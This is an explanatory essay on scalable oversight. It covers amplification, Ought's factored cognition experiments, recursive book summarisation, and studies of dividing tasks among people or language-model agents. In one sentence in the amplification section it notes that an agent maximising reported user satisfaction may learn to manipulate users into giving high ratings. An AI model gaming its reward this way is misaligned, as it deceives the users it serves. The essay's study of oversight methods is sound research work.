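# What a person can reliably do with one piece of a divided task in AI oversight

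## Why AI oversight would divide work among people with little time

Much of machine learning depends on a person who can tell good work from bad. Someone labels an image, or reads two answers and picks the better one, and training pushes the system toward what that person approved. This stops working when the task is too big or too hard for the person to judge alone. Methods that let people supervise AI systems on such tasks are called scalable oversight.

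Researchers have used the term "scalable oversight" in two slightly different senses. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues used it for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight while training a model. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, emphasized ability, asking how people can supervise systems that may outperform them at most of the skills a task requires. Dividing the work into pieces that an ordinary person can handle quickly, and using a great many people, might help with both the lack of time and the lack of skill.

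People already have too little time to check all of AI's work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. They know of no documented case in which a frontier AI company used a scalable oversight protocol in production, so the evidence on divided work comes from experiments and theory.

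An AI's work can be too much for one person to check even if the AI isn't superhuman. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) gives the example of an AI mediator that reads 1,000 people's opinions and writes a single statement for the group. No reader can keep 1,000 opinions in mind while checking whether the mediator made some up, but almost anyone could check whether the statement fairly represents one opinion. The paper names two solutions: giving the checker an AI assistant or dividing the checking into smaller tasks.

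Bowman and colleagues tried the first of these with people who had little time. They gave participants five minutes to answer multiple-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Four participants working alone got 49% right. On this task and a set of specialised exam questions, participants using a chat assistant that made frequent mistakes beat the assistant by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The groups were tiny and answered 100 questions per task, so the exact figures deserve little weight. A fifth reader scored 89% unaided under the same five-minute limit, so the limit evidently did not affect all five equally. Bowman and colleagues left that person out because their design needs people who lack the skill in question.

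### One pass through amplification and distillation

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the second option, decomposition, into a training method. The method was meant for tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, where one person can neither do the job nor judge someone else's attempt. Learning from actual results can be slow. For example, each data point on the long-run health of a transit system arrives about ten years late. Using a quicker substitute for the real goal can also go wrong, since an agent that learns to maximise reported user satisfaction may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

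Their method starts with a person, H, and a model, X, that answers questions. H receives a question, such as which of two designs for a public transit system is better. She asks a copy of X a subquestion, such as which design costs more to build, and then another, such as how well each design serves different groups of passengers. After a fixed number of subquestions, she writes her own answer to the original question. H and the copies of X together answer questions better than X alone, and strengthening a model through this kind of delegation is called amplification.

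In the next step, called distillation, the researchers train X to predict the answers that H and her copies of X produced together, without the subquestions, so that X can give answers of about the same quality on its own with less computation. H then works with the improved X in the next round.

At first X answers at random and is no help to H. She can still answer some easy questions herself, and X learns to copy those answers. Once X can handle easy questions, H can answer slightly harder ones by splitting them into easy ones, and X learns to copy those answers too. At each stage, X learns to imitate a system slightly better than itself. If all goes well, its answers eventually approximate those of an exponentially large team of copies of H.

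The standard for a good answer comes from H's choices about what to ask and how to weigh the replies, because X has no outside score to learn from. Those choices include value judgements, such as how much construction noise a faster commute is worth. This is why Christiano and colleagues keep a person in the loop at all.

Their experiments, however, used a hard-coded algorithm in place of a human H, on five toy problems with known solutions. In one, X must work out where item x ends up after a rule σ that shuffles up to 64 items is applied many times. The algorithm splits the question in half. To find σ²⁰(x), it asks where x is after ten applications, then where the item in that position goes after ten more. X learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown compared with a model trained directly on correct answers, so the training loop can be stable even though its target keeps changing.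 Christiano and colleagues say their experiments don't show whether people can decompose an interesting real problem.

The method needs a person to coordinate several copies of X so that together they do better than one copy. The argument that this can work is that human organisations often outperform individuals, and that the copies should in some respects be easier to manage than employees. They have no office politics, they can work one after another if the task won't run in parallel, and X can still learn from a team of ten that does only 10% better than one member. I think the comparison supports less than it seems to, because members of an organisation know what it is for and remember what they did last week, while the copies of X start fresh on each subquestion.

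### The factored cognition hypothesis

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, took the question that the toy problems had left open and studied it in people. Factored cognition means solving a hard problem by dividing the thinking into many small, self-contained pieces done by separate workers. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a 2023 course on AI safety, gives the hypothesis that people can solve difficult problems this way, with contributions that mostly need little context and come from individuals who don't know the big picture.

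The limit on time is part of the hypothesis. In Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, each worker has 15 minutes for a short task, and a later relay experiment with mathematics problems allowed ten. The hypothesis also includes the requirement that each subtask be self-contained. The worker has no memory of the project and no colleague to ask, so everything she needs must be in her workspace, the page that holds her question and any notes or subanswers. A person under these limits is a bounded worker. The root question is the top-level question that the whole decomposition is meant to answer.

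Ought hopes for a procedure that can reach any achievable quality of solution, on any task, by calling on a worker some finite number of times. Anyone who wanted a better answer could then pay for more hours of work.

In an example from the course summary, someone with no training in theoretical physics has 15 minutes to answer a question about field theory and supersymmetry, which isn't enough. If this person gets 100 assistants with 15 minutes each, and every assistant gets 100 more, then 10,101 people do about 2,500 hours of work in total. That is more than a year of full-time labour, but none of them has thought about physics for longer than 15 minutes.

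*AGISF Week 4* leaves open whether they would get there but leans toward doubt, at least where every worker starts with the same ordinary background knowledge. One case offered against the hypothesis is the 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a large crowd of amateurs advised by strong players. It's weak evidence, since the crowd chose its moves by vote, which pools opinions and doesn't divide up the thinking. The Moon landing, which no individual could have managed, is a case in favor, but it is also weak evidence because the engineers spent years on it and knew the overall goal.

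A harder case is a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A student reaches it after weeks of easier exercises, having picked up concepts and habits that nobody wrote down. A bounded worker has only the problem and a short time to work on it, so the decomposition would have to supply those concepts and habits in writing. It isn't obvious how to do that, or that it can always be done.

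### Why anyone would limit a worker on purpose

Despite those doubts, limiting how long capable people can work has a purpose, which mostly concerns what an overseer can see.

When every contribution is short and written down, somebody else can read it and judge whether it was reasonable, which is not possible with a long stretch of private thought. This is why Ought worries about what should happen to a worker's clock while she waits for answers to her subquestions. Stopping the clock would give her extra time to think, which Ought regards as breaking one of the project's key constraints. It prefers to hand her page to a new worker when the answers come back. Anything she did not write in the notes is then lost, so that no one can build up an understanding that steers the result without others seeing it.

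Short steps are also easier for a machine to imitate. In the toy experiments, direct training took tens of millions of examples of correct answers, while learning to divide the questions took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposing algorithm, depending on the task. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to require many more calls, but they expect that learning to divide a task will often remain much easier than learning to do it.

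Adding workers is easier, too, when a job takes ten or fifteen minutes and requires no previous experience with the project. Any suitable person can do it, and a manager can add a thousand people without briefing each one. Ought also wants to show people less because some inputs might cause a worker to malfunction if she saw them whole. Other workers could examine such an input piece by piece.

Distillation trains a model only on questions and final answers, so it discards the steps that led to those answers. Christiano and colleagues accept that the trained model may solve a task in a totally different way from the tree of subquestions behind its training data. A sceptic could therefore ask why we shouldn't let a few well-informed experts talk the question through in the normal way and train on their conclusions. For questions that experts can settle, I don't see a good reply. The tree is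 worth using for questions that no group of experts could answer reliably by talking, because the small steps give people grounds to trust the answer. Even then, reading the steps tells an overseer how the training answers were produced, but not how the finished model reaches its own answers.

Customers already divide jobs among strangers on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where crowd workers label images and transcribe audio (MIT Technology Review, 2020). The customer usually decides in advance how to divide the work. Every worker gets the same sort of item, the customer already knows how to combine the results, and one person's label rarely changes what the next person has to do. A bounded worker in a factored cognition tree, however, often has to divide the work herself. She reads a question she may only half understand, decides what to ask the people below her, who depend on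 how well she phrases it, and judges what to make of their replies.

An ordinary team does leave such decisions to its members, but it also gives them the context they need to make them. Members know the goal, can ask a colleague what a confusing request is for, and can speak up when they notice that the plan has gone wrong. The bounded worker has more to decide than the image labeller and far less context than the team member, so experience with either kind of work carries over only in part.

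*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue for competing answers in short turns and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Each side gains by exposing the other's errors, so the debate should follow a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments to a claim the judge can assess. There is little evidence that debate works at scale, and the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as primarily theoretical.

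Suppose a tree of bounded workers compares the two transit designs and recommends the worse one. Someone near the bottom may have misread a construction estimate because she had ten minutes and needed thirty. Or everyone at the bottom may have answered well, but the worker at the top never asked how years of digging would affect the streets along the route. Ought expects both kinds of failure and warns that some may go unnoticed because no one can see the big picture. More time might have prevented the misreading, but the other workers could not have made up for the unasked question by working more carefully. We therefore need to distinguish the limits of the person from those created by the way the work was divided.

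## Ways of dividing a task and putting the answers together

How someone divides a task determines what each worker can see, and so which mistakes she can notice. It also determines who combines the answers, a step called recomposition.

The simplest arrangement is a relay. A worker receives the problem and the notes of everyone before her, works until her time runs out, and returns the notes with her additions. Nobody has to merge separate answers, but only one person can work at a time. A tree of questions lets many people work at once. Each worker receives one question, answers it directly or asks subquestions first, and returns her answer to the page where the question was asked. Claim trees have a similar shape, but each worker judges one step of a finished argument and returns a verdict.

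### The workspace in Ought's question tree

In the design Ought described in 2018, every question has its own workspace, and a different person works in each one. In one version, each person could use four commands: ask a subquestion, reply to the question they had received, view an object that the workspace mentioned but didn't show, or create a reference to the workspace itself.

Ought treats this person as a stateless map from contexts to actions. A context is a snapshot of the workspace, and an action is a single move, such as asking a subquestion. "Stateless" means that her choice depends only on what is in the workspace, and she should need at most a few minutes to make it. A second map, the transition function, takes a context and an action and produces new contexts. If she asks a subquestion, the result is a new workspace for the subquestion and an updated copy of her own, which is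 set aside until the reply arrives. Repeating these two steps builds the whole tree of questions.

Real people aren't stateless, and two people given the same page may do different things. Ought admits that treating all workers as identical is obviously false, but this simplification lets the system reuse an earlier action, without asking anyone, when exactly the same page turns up again.

Each workspace also has a budget, which in Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) is an amount of time. A worker uses this time by working on the page and can pass some of it to any subquestion she creates. The more subquestions she asks, the less time she can give to each. The update also describes limits on bandwidth, the amount of information a worker receives and returns in one subtask. Ought set these limits by capping the number of characters that could enter and leave a workspace.

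To save effort, Ought let some participants act as oracles, with unlimited budgets and full background information. The oracles answered the subquestions that would reveal least about whether decomposition works. This was sensible, but a tree of subquestions completed with their help includes answers from people who did not have the limited budget and information of an ordinary worker.

Character limits would rule out most interesting questions if each message had to contain all the relevant text. A worker couldn't ask why the hero of a novel crashed his car, because her question would have to include the novel, and she couldn't receive a long essay in reply. Ought solves this with pointers, which are references to objects stored elsewhere. A message consists of text and pointers to other messages, which can contain pointers of their own. A worker can therefore pass on an entire book as "#1"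 without having read it, and the next worker can open only the part she needs.

### A Fermi estimate in the tree

A Fermi estimate is a rough calculation built from guessed quantities. One way to produce such an estimate with a tree of questions is to ask for lower and upper bounds on each quantity and then combine them. Suppose the root question is how many hours a year the people of a city of one million spend waiting for buses (the numbers here are invented).

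1. The root workspace has a budget of 40 minutes. The first worker spends 5 minutes choosing two subquestions. She asks how many bus trips an average inhabitant makes in a year, and passes on 20 minutes. She also asks how long a passenger waits per trip, and passes on 8 minutes and a pointer to the timetable, which she hasn't opened. Seven minutes remain for putting the answers together.
2. The worker who receives the question about trips can't guess the number directly. She spends 4 minutes dividing it again and gives 6 minutes each to two new subquestions. The replies are that 10% to 20% of inhabitants use the bus regularly, and that a regular passenger makes 500 to 1,000 trips a year. Multiplying the bounds gives 50 to 200 trips per inhabitant, and this range goes back up to the root page.
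3. The worker on waiting times opens the timetable and returns a range of 3 to 12 minutes.
4. A new worker opens the root page and finds both ranges. The lower bound is 1,000,000 × 50 × 3 minutes, or 2.5 million hours. The upper bound is 1,000,000 × 200 × 12 minutes, or 40 million hours. For a single figure she takes the geometric mean, √(2.5 × 40), and answers 10 million hours.

Nobody in this tree worked for more than 8 minutes or needed to know much about buses. But the result could be wrong if workers understood the word "trip" differently. Suppose the people counting trips treat a journey with a change of buses as one trip, while the worker on waiting times reports the wait at a single stop. The total then leaves out the wait for the second bus. Each answer is correct as its author understood the question, and the worker who multiplies them can't see the mismatch because they are given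 only two ranges of numbers.

### Running an algorithm and finding one

The tree can carry out procedures far more complicated than this one. To add up a list of numbers, for instance, someone can store the list as its first number and a pointer to the rest. A worker returns 0 if her list is empty. Otherwise, she asks another worker for the sum of the rest and adds the first number to the reply. For the list 3, 5, 2, the replies coming back up the tree are 0, 2, 7 and then 10.

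This example uses conditions, stored data and questions that lead to further questions of the same kind, which is nearly all a simple programming language needs. Workers could act as the interpreter for such a language, each applying one of its rules to one expression. They could then run any program that fit within the budget, without knowing what it was for. Ought concludes that when a tree fails on a problem that some algorithm can solve, the tree could still have run that algorithm, so the difficulty lies in coming up with the algorithm through short tasks.

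The ability to follow any set of instructions doesn't help a worker write them. Ought suggests asking about the method first. A worker can ask which approach to take to problem #1, get back a pointer to approach #2, and then ask for the result of applying #2 to #1. A bigger budget for the question about method might turn up a completely different approach, and workers can also ask how to look for one. But people with a few minutes each have to answer these questions too. The factored cognition hypothesis asserts that their contributions can add up to a good method, and the fact that a tree can run any algorithm is no evidence for it.

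An algorithm that works may also require too much work. For example, a question about probabilities might have thirty unknowns, each either true or false. Workers could answer it exactly by listing every combination, removing those that conflict with the evidence and rescaling the probabilities of the rest, but there are more than a billion combinations. Ought was willing to accept this much work because it expected trained models to replace most of the tree eventually. A team of people would need an algorithm that requires less work, and someone would have to find it.

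Another option is to decide how to divide the task before work begins. Ought's *Factored Cognition* uses "recipe" for a program that describes how to break down a task. With a recipe, workers don't have to choose subquestions, but whoever writes it must know in advance which parts of the task depend on one another.

### Splitting a book and merging the summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used a fixed procedure to summarise whole books, mostly novels. Their model, a version of GPT-3, could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so the books had to be divided for the model as much as for the people.

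An algorithm cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, or about 200 passages for an average book. The model summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and continued level by level until a single summary remained. A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so the model also received as many of the preceding summaries from the same level as would fit.

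People supplied the training data for one summary at a time. A labeller received either a passage or a string of lower-level summaries, along with the preceding summaries, and then either wrote a summary or chose the better of two written by the model. For a passage from the book, reading took about 2.5 minutes, writing a summary 4 minutes and comparing two summaries 1.5 minutes. Reading a whole book took over 12 hours and summarising it another hour, together more than 50 times as long as one of the small tasks.

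Labellers judged a summary only against the text in front of them, not against the book. If a lower-level summary named the wrong murderer, a higher-level summary that repeated the name counted as accurate. Wu and colleagues would have liked labellers to consult the original when their input looked confused or contradictory, but decided against it because of the model's short context and the extra complexity for everyone involved.

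The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads. Two people read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the model's summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and just over 15% got a 5. Human summaries sometimes got these ratings too, but on average the model's summaries scored far lower than the human ones. The model's whole-book summaries also scored well below its summaries of individual pieces, because mistakes from every level ended up in the final text.

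Many of the summaries read like a list of events. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. The model also mixed up characters, and Wu and colleagues think stringing summaries together made this worse.

Other mistakes came from missing context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, and the model wrote that he wanted her hand in marriage. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he was asking for a dance. A longer passage would have prevented this mistake, but longer passages won't always help. A small sign of resentment between two characters may not deserve a place in any chapter summary, even if dozens of such signs add up to the main theme of the novel. If the workers below reasonably leave out every sign, the worker at the top can't recover the theme from their summaries.

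Merging was harder for the human labellers too, and they agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Moving the boundaries between passages at random also changed the final summaries considerably. Nonfiction did better than fiction, with five of the six nonfiction books among the seven best-rated. That may be because nonfiction chapters depend less on one another, though Wu and colleagues don't regard six books as strong evidence.

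### Letting a language model divide the work

In crowd-work systems such as CrowdForge and Turkomatic, workers did some of the dividing. A language model can also divide tasks, and can learn from experience which divisions people find useful.

In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had programmers repair incorrect programs that GPT-4 had written for difficult contest problems. GPT-4 first divided each program into smaller functions, with a description of what each was meant to do. For each repair, a programmer received the problem, a few example tests and the divided program.

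To compare divisions, Wen and colleagues defined the assistive value of a divided program A as

η(A) = ∫₀ᵀ eval(Aₜ) dt,

where Aₜ is the program after a person has worked on it for time t, and eval is the share of test cases it passes. If a program fails every test until someone fixes it completely after 20 minutes, its value over an hour is 40. If the fix comes after 10 minutes, the value is 50. The measure therefore rewards divisions that help people repair a program quickly as well as fully.

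Researchers collected programmers' repairs of programs that had been divided in different ways, along with the programmers' comments on what had helped or got in the way. They used these as examples in a model's prompts. The model learned to criticise a division, revise it in response, and choose the most helpful of several versions.

Thirty Python programmers, 11 of them experts, took part for a total of 177 hours. With the learned divisions, non-experts fully repaired 63.3% of the programs, compared with 30% of the undivided originals. Experts repaired 90%, compared with 56.7%. The divisions also cut the time non-experts needed to get programs passing an average of 68% of test cases from 40 minutes to 12. Almost all of the benefit came on hard problems. These results are from 2024, and a stronger model would leave different mistakes for people to find.

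Each programmer saw the whole divided program, so none of them was a bounded worker. This probably mattered a great deal. In one example, the problem involved doors that affect one another, but the model wrote a separate function to handle a single door. Programmers could see from this structure that the program's mistake was to treat the doors as independent. Someone who received only the single-door function might have found nothing to correct.

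People also did no better than chance when they used intuition to pick the more helpful of two divisions of a program, choosing correctly 49.5% of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 62.5% after seeing examples of earlier repairs, and GPT-4 did better still. The human result is a bad sign for question trees, where every worker relies on her own sense of what to ask, although dividing a question oneself is different from choosing between two finished divisions of a program.

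The model in this study chose only where to divide the task. In some later systems, a model also chooses which uncertain pieces to send to a person.

### How small the pieces should be

Smaller pieces give each worker less to keep in mind but require more handovers. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, tested this trade-off on value added tax. The workers were all copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, an inexpensive language model from Anthropic, and no people took part.

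The task was to work out the tax on an invoice in five steps: classify the goods or services, decide which country's rules apply, look up the rate, check for exemptions, and determine whether the supplier charges the tax or the customer accounts for it (the "reverse charge"). Each worker received the invoice details its steps required and the records from earlier steps, and returned records in a fixed format. Santos changed only how many workers shared the five steps, keeping the model, tools, rules and checks the same. He ran 40 invented cases five times each, so each row below covers 200 runs.

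| Workers | How they shared the steps | Correct | Wrong runs | First error in choice of country | First error in rate | First error in final step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five together | 72% | 56 | 23 | 0 | 33 |
| 2 | Classification and country; the rest | 83% | 34 | 0 | 15 | 19 |
| 3 | Classification; country; the rest | 83% | 34 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| 5 | One step each | 77% | 46 | 6 | 1 | 39 |

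With five workers, 39 of the 46 wrong runs first went wrong at the final step, where one worker had to reconcile records that others had produced. With a single worker, 33 of the 56 wrong runs first went wrong there. Santos concludes that the finest division moved the errors without removing them. The comparison with the single worker is a little misleading because he counted only the first error in each run. Some runs that would have failed on the choice of country may have got far enough to fail later. The two- and three-worker versions are a better comparison because they also had few errors or none in the choice of country. They had only about half as many failures at the final step as the five-worker version, and in both, one worker handled the rate, the exemptions and the final step together.

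The pattern isn't firmly established. Before seeing any results, Santos decided that a middle-sized division would have to beat both extremes to count as best. Two workers beat five by 6 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.5 to 12.5, so the hypothesis that a middle size is best remains unsupported. The gain over a single worker might also come from the extra text in the prompts. A single agent given a longer prompt, with about as much text as the two workers used in total, got 76.5% right, which wasn't reliably different from the two workers' 83%. Santos estimates that a proper test would take about 90 cases.

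The tie between two and three workers suggests that where the task is split may matter more than how many times it is split. Santos tentatively recommends splitting this task once, between deciding which country's rules apply and working out the tax.

More handovers also made false information more damaging. Santos replaced one record in each case with a wrong one in the correct format, so the automatic checks would not reject it. Accuracy fell by 31.5 points with one worker and by 46 to 48.5 points with several.

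Santos himself had made a mistake while dividing the task. The worker on the final step had to calculate the tax but didn't receive the invoice amounts, so it could do the calculation only if an earlier worker happened to copy them into a record. Santos corrected the omission and ran the main experiment again. Anyone who divides a task has to list what each piece requires, and it is easy to leave out something that was always in view when one worker did the whole job.

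The best size may well be different for people. A person has to read before she can judge, and in the book study the reading took longer than the comparison. Wu and colleagues therefore had labellers make about three comparisons for each passage they read. If two people need the same background, cutting a task in half doesn't halve the reading. But a person who finds an amount missing can ask for it, if her workspace allows questions. Ought considered clarifying questions as a possible addition to its design.

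## What short time and no memory of the task cost a worker

A worker with a ten-minute limit has to spend part of that time reading the question and whatever earlier workers left in her workspace. If the limit is T minutes and reading takes r, she has T − r minutes for useful work, so each useful minute requires T / (T − r) minutes of labour. When T = 10 and r = 8, she has two useful minutes, and each requires five minutes of labour.

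Someone working alone reads the problem only once. If it takes 8 minutes to read and 40 to solve, she finishes in 48 minutes. In a relay where each person has ten minutes, each would have only two left for solving after reading the problem. The relay would need 20 people and 200 minutes of labour, including 160 minutes of reading.

Raising the limit from 10 minutes to 15 gives the same reader seven useful minutes instead of two, and the multiplier drops from five to just over two. But if reading takes up the whole limit, no number of workers will finish the job.

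The formula is optimistic because it treats twenty periods of two minutes as equal to 40 minutes of thought. A step that takes five minutes of unbroken concentration won't fit into any of them. The formula also leaves out the time a worker needs to write notes for the next person. Spending one minute on notes would halve her useful time and raise the multiplier to ten. Good notes can make up for the lost time. If a worker spends her whole turn tidying the page and cuts the reading time from 8 minutes to 6, the relay loses two useful minutes on that turn and gains two on every later one.

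A tree of questions shortens each page, but several people may have to read the same page. In Ought's thought experiment about the physics question, the assistants reply immediately, so the person who asked never loses her train of thought. Real assistants take time, and under the rule Ought prefers, a new worker takes over the page when a reply comes back. If a page takes three minutes to read and its workers ask three subquestions one after another, four people must read it, for a total of 12 minutes.

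Ought saw this overhead in late 2018, when it gave groups of seven to ten people reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. In most sessions each person had 90 seconds per workspace. Questions that would take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one or two hours this way. If those are hours on the clock, the total labour was greater, since several people worked at once. The groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted in their one-hour sessions, though Ought was confident that they could learn to solve them reliably with more practice and time.

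### Ought's relay of programmers

From September to November 2018, Ought tested the relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player read the problem, made notes in a shared document and wrote code in a shared editor. After ten minutes a new player, who had seen none of this work, took over both. The chain ended when someone found the correct answer, which the website could check automatically.

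In all, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours and solved four.

Ought estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem. The relays spent an average of 72 minutes on each, so one person could have solved many of them in the same time. But the players were spread very unevenly across the problems. Ought's progress update counted 281 turns, and 15 of the 40 problems had fewer than five. Many of the relays may have failed only because too few people worked on them.

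In one chain, three players working on a puzzle called Prize Strings quickly built on one another's work and reached the answer in at most half an hour, which is no slower than a person working alone. In another chain, players on a different puzzle took thirteen turns and reached an answer that was wrong by only 0.00000001, and Ought counted it as unsolved.

The longest chain had 41 players, who together could have spent nearly seven hours on the problem, more than four times Ought's highest estimate for one person. The program had to track which digits a number contained, but one line failed to mark the first digit as present. This bug was still there at the last player's turn and was probably one reason the chain failed. Finding it required understanding both the problem and a fairly large program, and ten minutes was rarely enough for both, so another player with the same ten minutes might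 not have helped.

Ought warned that it had not rigorously compared the relay with people working alone. Most of the relay times came from unfinished problems, so the true times would have been longer, but experienced players might have been faster. Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than people working alone on Project Euler problems. It also noted that some players couldn't have solved these problems even with unlimited time, so it is hard to say how many of the failures came from dividing the work.

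One player later recalled opening some problems to find ten pages of notes and no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the earlier attempts took the full ten minutes. The player made the most progress when the notes set out a specific task. On a problem about prime numbers, for example, the program clearly needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. The player could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

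That handover worked because the next step was a self-contained subtask. Few players prepared such steps at first. To do well as a group, they had to make the next person's turn easier instead of getting as far as they could themselves, and Ought found that players usually took several turns to learn this. They also couldn't tell whether to trust a stranger's code, and some of it did contain bugs. Tests for the finished parts helped, probably because the next player could then rely on those parts without reading them closely.

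### Small tasks that someone else has prepared

Programmers did much better in a later experiment with a similar time limit. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, Aghayi and LaToza had 28 developers write server code for an online shop in four-hour sessions. Fourteen worked alone on nine written requests, with their usual tools and access to all 2,035 lines of an existing project.

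The other 14 formed two crowds of seven developers, who worked at the same time on small pieces called microtasks. In some microtasks, a developer received a description of what one function should do and the code others had written for it so far. She picked one thing the function didn't do yet, wrote a test for it and then wrote the code, all within 15 minutes. In other microtasks, she reviewed someone else's contribution and accepted or rejected it. She couldn't see the rest of the program.

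| Average result | One developer alone | Crowd of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes until a developer's first line of code | 52 | 39 |
| Minutes until a developer's first finished task | 164 | 44 |
| Lines of code in that task, including tests | 51 | 7 |
| Required behaviours working at the end, out of 39 | 5.3 | 29.5 |
| Working behaviours per developer per hour | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Reviewers' rating of the code, from 1 to 5 | 3.3 | 3.7 |

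Aghayi and LaToza conclude that microtasks cut the time newcomers need for a first contribution by a factor of 3.7. Much of the reduction comes from the contributions being smaller, since developers wrote about one line of non-test code every three minutes with either kind of task. Those given microtasks wrote four lines in the 12 minutes they spent on their first one, while those given ordinary tasks wrote 51 lines in 156 minutes.

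The time between starting the first task and writing its first line is a better measure of orientation. It was 7 minutes for crowd members and 45 minutes for developers working alone. Crowd members had already spent 31 minutes on tutorials and getting to know an unfamiliar programming environment, compared with 8 minutes for solo developers. But they did this only once and then worked on about 32 microtasks each. Some of the 45 minutes went on installing software, which the crowds didn't have to do, so the smaller tasks don't explain the whole difference.

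Missing context sometimes saved time. Both groups could store data with a simple set of commands, without knowing how the database behind them worked. The developers working alone could see the code behind these commands, and some went to read about the database online. Crowd members couldn't see the code and had no trouble using the commands. So a worker who sees less may waste less time on things she doesn't need, if whoever prepared the task was right about what she needs.

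With seven times as many people, the crowds completed five to six times as much work. Each developer got about 25% less done per hour, a much smaller loss than the fivefold one in the example of the ten-minute reader. Crowd members spent about 40% of their time on things other than microtasks, such as answering questions, skipping tasks, reading announcements and taking breaks. They also replaced a lot of one another's work, and only 54% of the code they submitted remained at the end. Aghayi and LaToza didn't test an ordinary team of seven, so we don't know whether microtasks would be faster than normal cooperation.

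The four reviewers, who didn't know which programs came from crowds, rated the crowd programs slightly higher. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and with only two crowd programs, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in either direction. Crowd members rejected about 40% of the contributions they reviewed, so this checking may account for much of the final code's quality.

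The researchers also had to write a description of each function that contained everything a developer needed to know, and they didn't count the time this took. Aghayi and LaToza mention an industrial project in which a designer and an engineer spent two weeks preparing work for six people, who then took four weeks to build a web application. Some of that preparation was design work that any project would need, but it suggests how much thinking can be needed before the first short task begins.

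The relay players had to both find a method and carry it out in ten-minute turns. The crowds received a program that someone with a view of the whole had already divided into functions. Online shops are also more routine than Project Euler puzzles, and crowd members could ask one another questions, so comparing the two experiments can't isolate the effect of dividing the task in advance. Still, the crowds' results suggest that short time isn't a great handicap once somebody has divided the task well. They give much less support to a tree in which workers with 15 minutes each must also divide the task.

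### A problem halfway through a textbook

The developers in the crowds knew nothing about the project, but all had at least six months' experience with JavaScript, and half had been programming for four years or more. A bounded worker given a textbook problem may have no such background.

A typical exercise from the middle of an algebra textbook is to show that every group with 15 elements is cyclic. A group is a set with an operation that behaves somewhat like addition, and it is cyclic if repeating the operation on one element produces all the others. A student who has reached that point in the book can solve the problem in a few minutes.

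1. She recalls a theorem about subgroups, the smaller groups inside a group. It implies that the number of subgroups with 3 elements must divide 5 and leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. Only the number 1 fits.
2. By the same theorem, the number of subgroups with 5 elements must divide 3 and leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Again, only 1 fits.
3. These two subgroups contain seven different elements between them, because they share only the identity, the element that plays the role of zero. Eight elements remain.
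4. Repeating any element produces a subgroup whose size divides 15. For the remaining eight, the size can't be 1, 3 or 5, so it must be 15. Any of them produces the whole group.

A worker who had never heard of groups could do much of this. She could find the divisors of 5 that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, or subtract 7 from 15. She could also ask what "cyclic" means. The reply would mention groups and elements, so she would need to ask about those too, and about subgroups, before she could understand the theorem. Other people could answer all these questions, but she would still have to read the answers and understand them well enough to use them. That could easily take longer than her time limit, and the next worker on the page would have to start again.

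Even with every definition in front of her, the worker would have no particular reason to start counting subgroups. The student does so because it worked in a dozen problems she has already solved. She may not be able to explain how this problem resembles those, but practice has made her try the method without being prompted. In a tree, a worker gets only the information that someone requests, and she can't request a method if nothing on her page suggests that it exists.

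A large enough tree could overcome some of these limits. Some workers could each study one page of the textbook and write a short guide to its methods, while others matched the guides to the problem. Or the workers could try every method. Either approach might find the theorem about subgroups, but it would take vastly more labour than the few minutes a student needs. Ought had very large trees in mind, so a few dozen people failing to solve a textbook problem wouldn't refute the hypothesis.

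For a team of people, recruiting workers who already know algebra would be much simpler. These workers would recognise the kind of problem, even with no memory of the particular task. But a team can't recruit people who know a new subject if nobody has spent the weeks needed to learn it.

### Seeing only a sentence or two

After watching people rush through 90-second tasks, Ought came to prefer limits on bandwidth to limits on time. A worker might have unlimited time but be able to read and write at most 400 characters. This still forces people to divide the work, but it removes the rush, which Ought thought might be making the problems harder than necessary.

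Safety is another reason to limit bandwidth, and it calls for a much stricter limit. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders distinguishes two kinds of overseer, the person whose judgement an amplified system multiplies. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, and can look at as much material as she has time for. A low-bandwidth overseer can receive only messages from a limited set. She can pass on a pointer to a long document but can't open the document.

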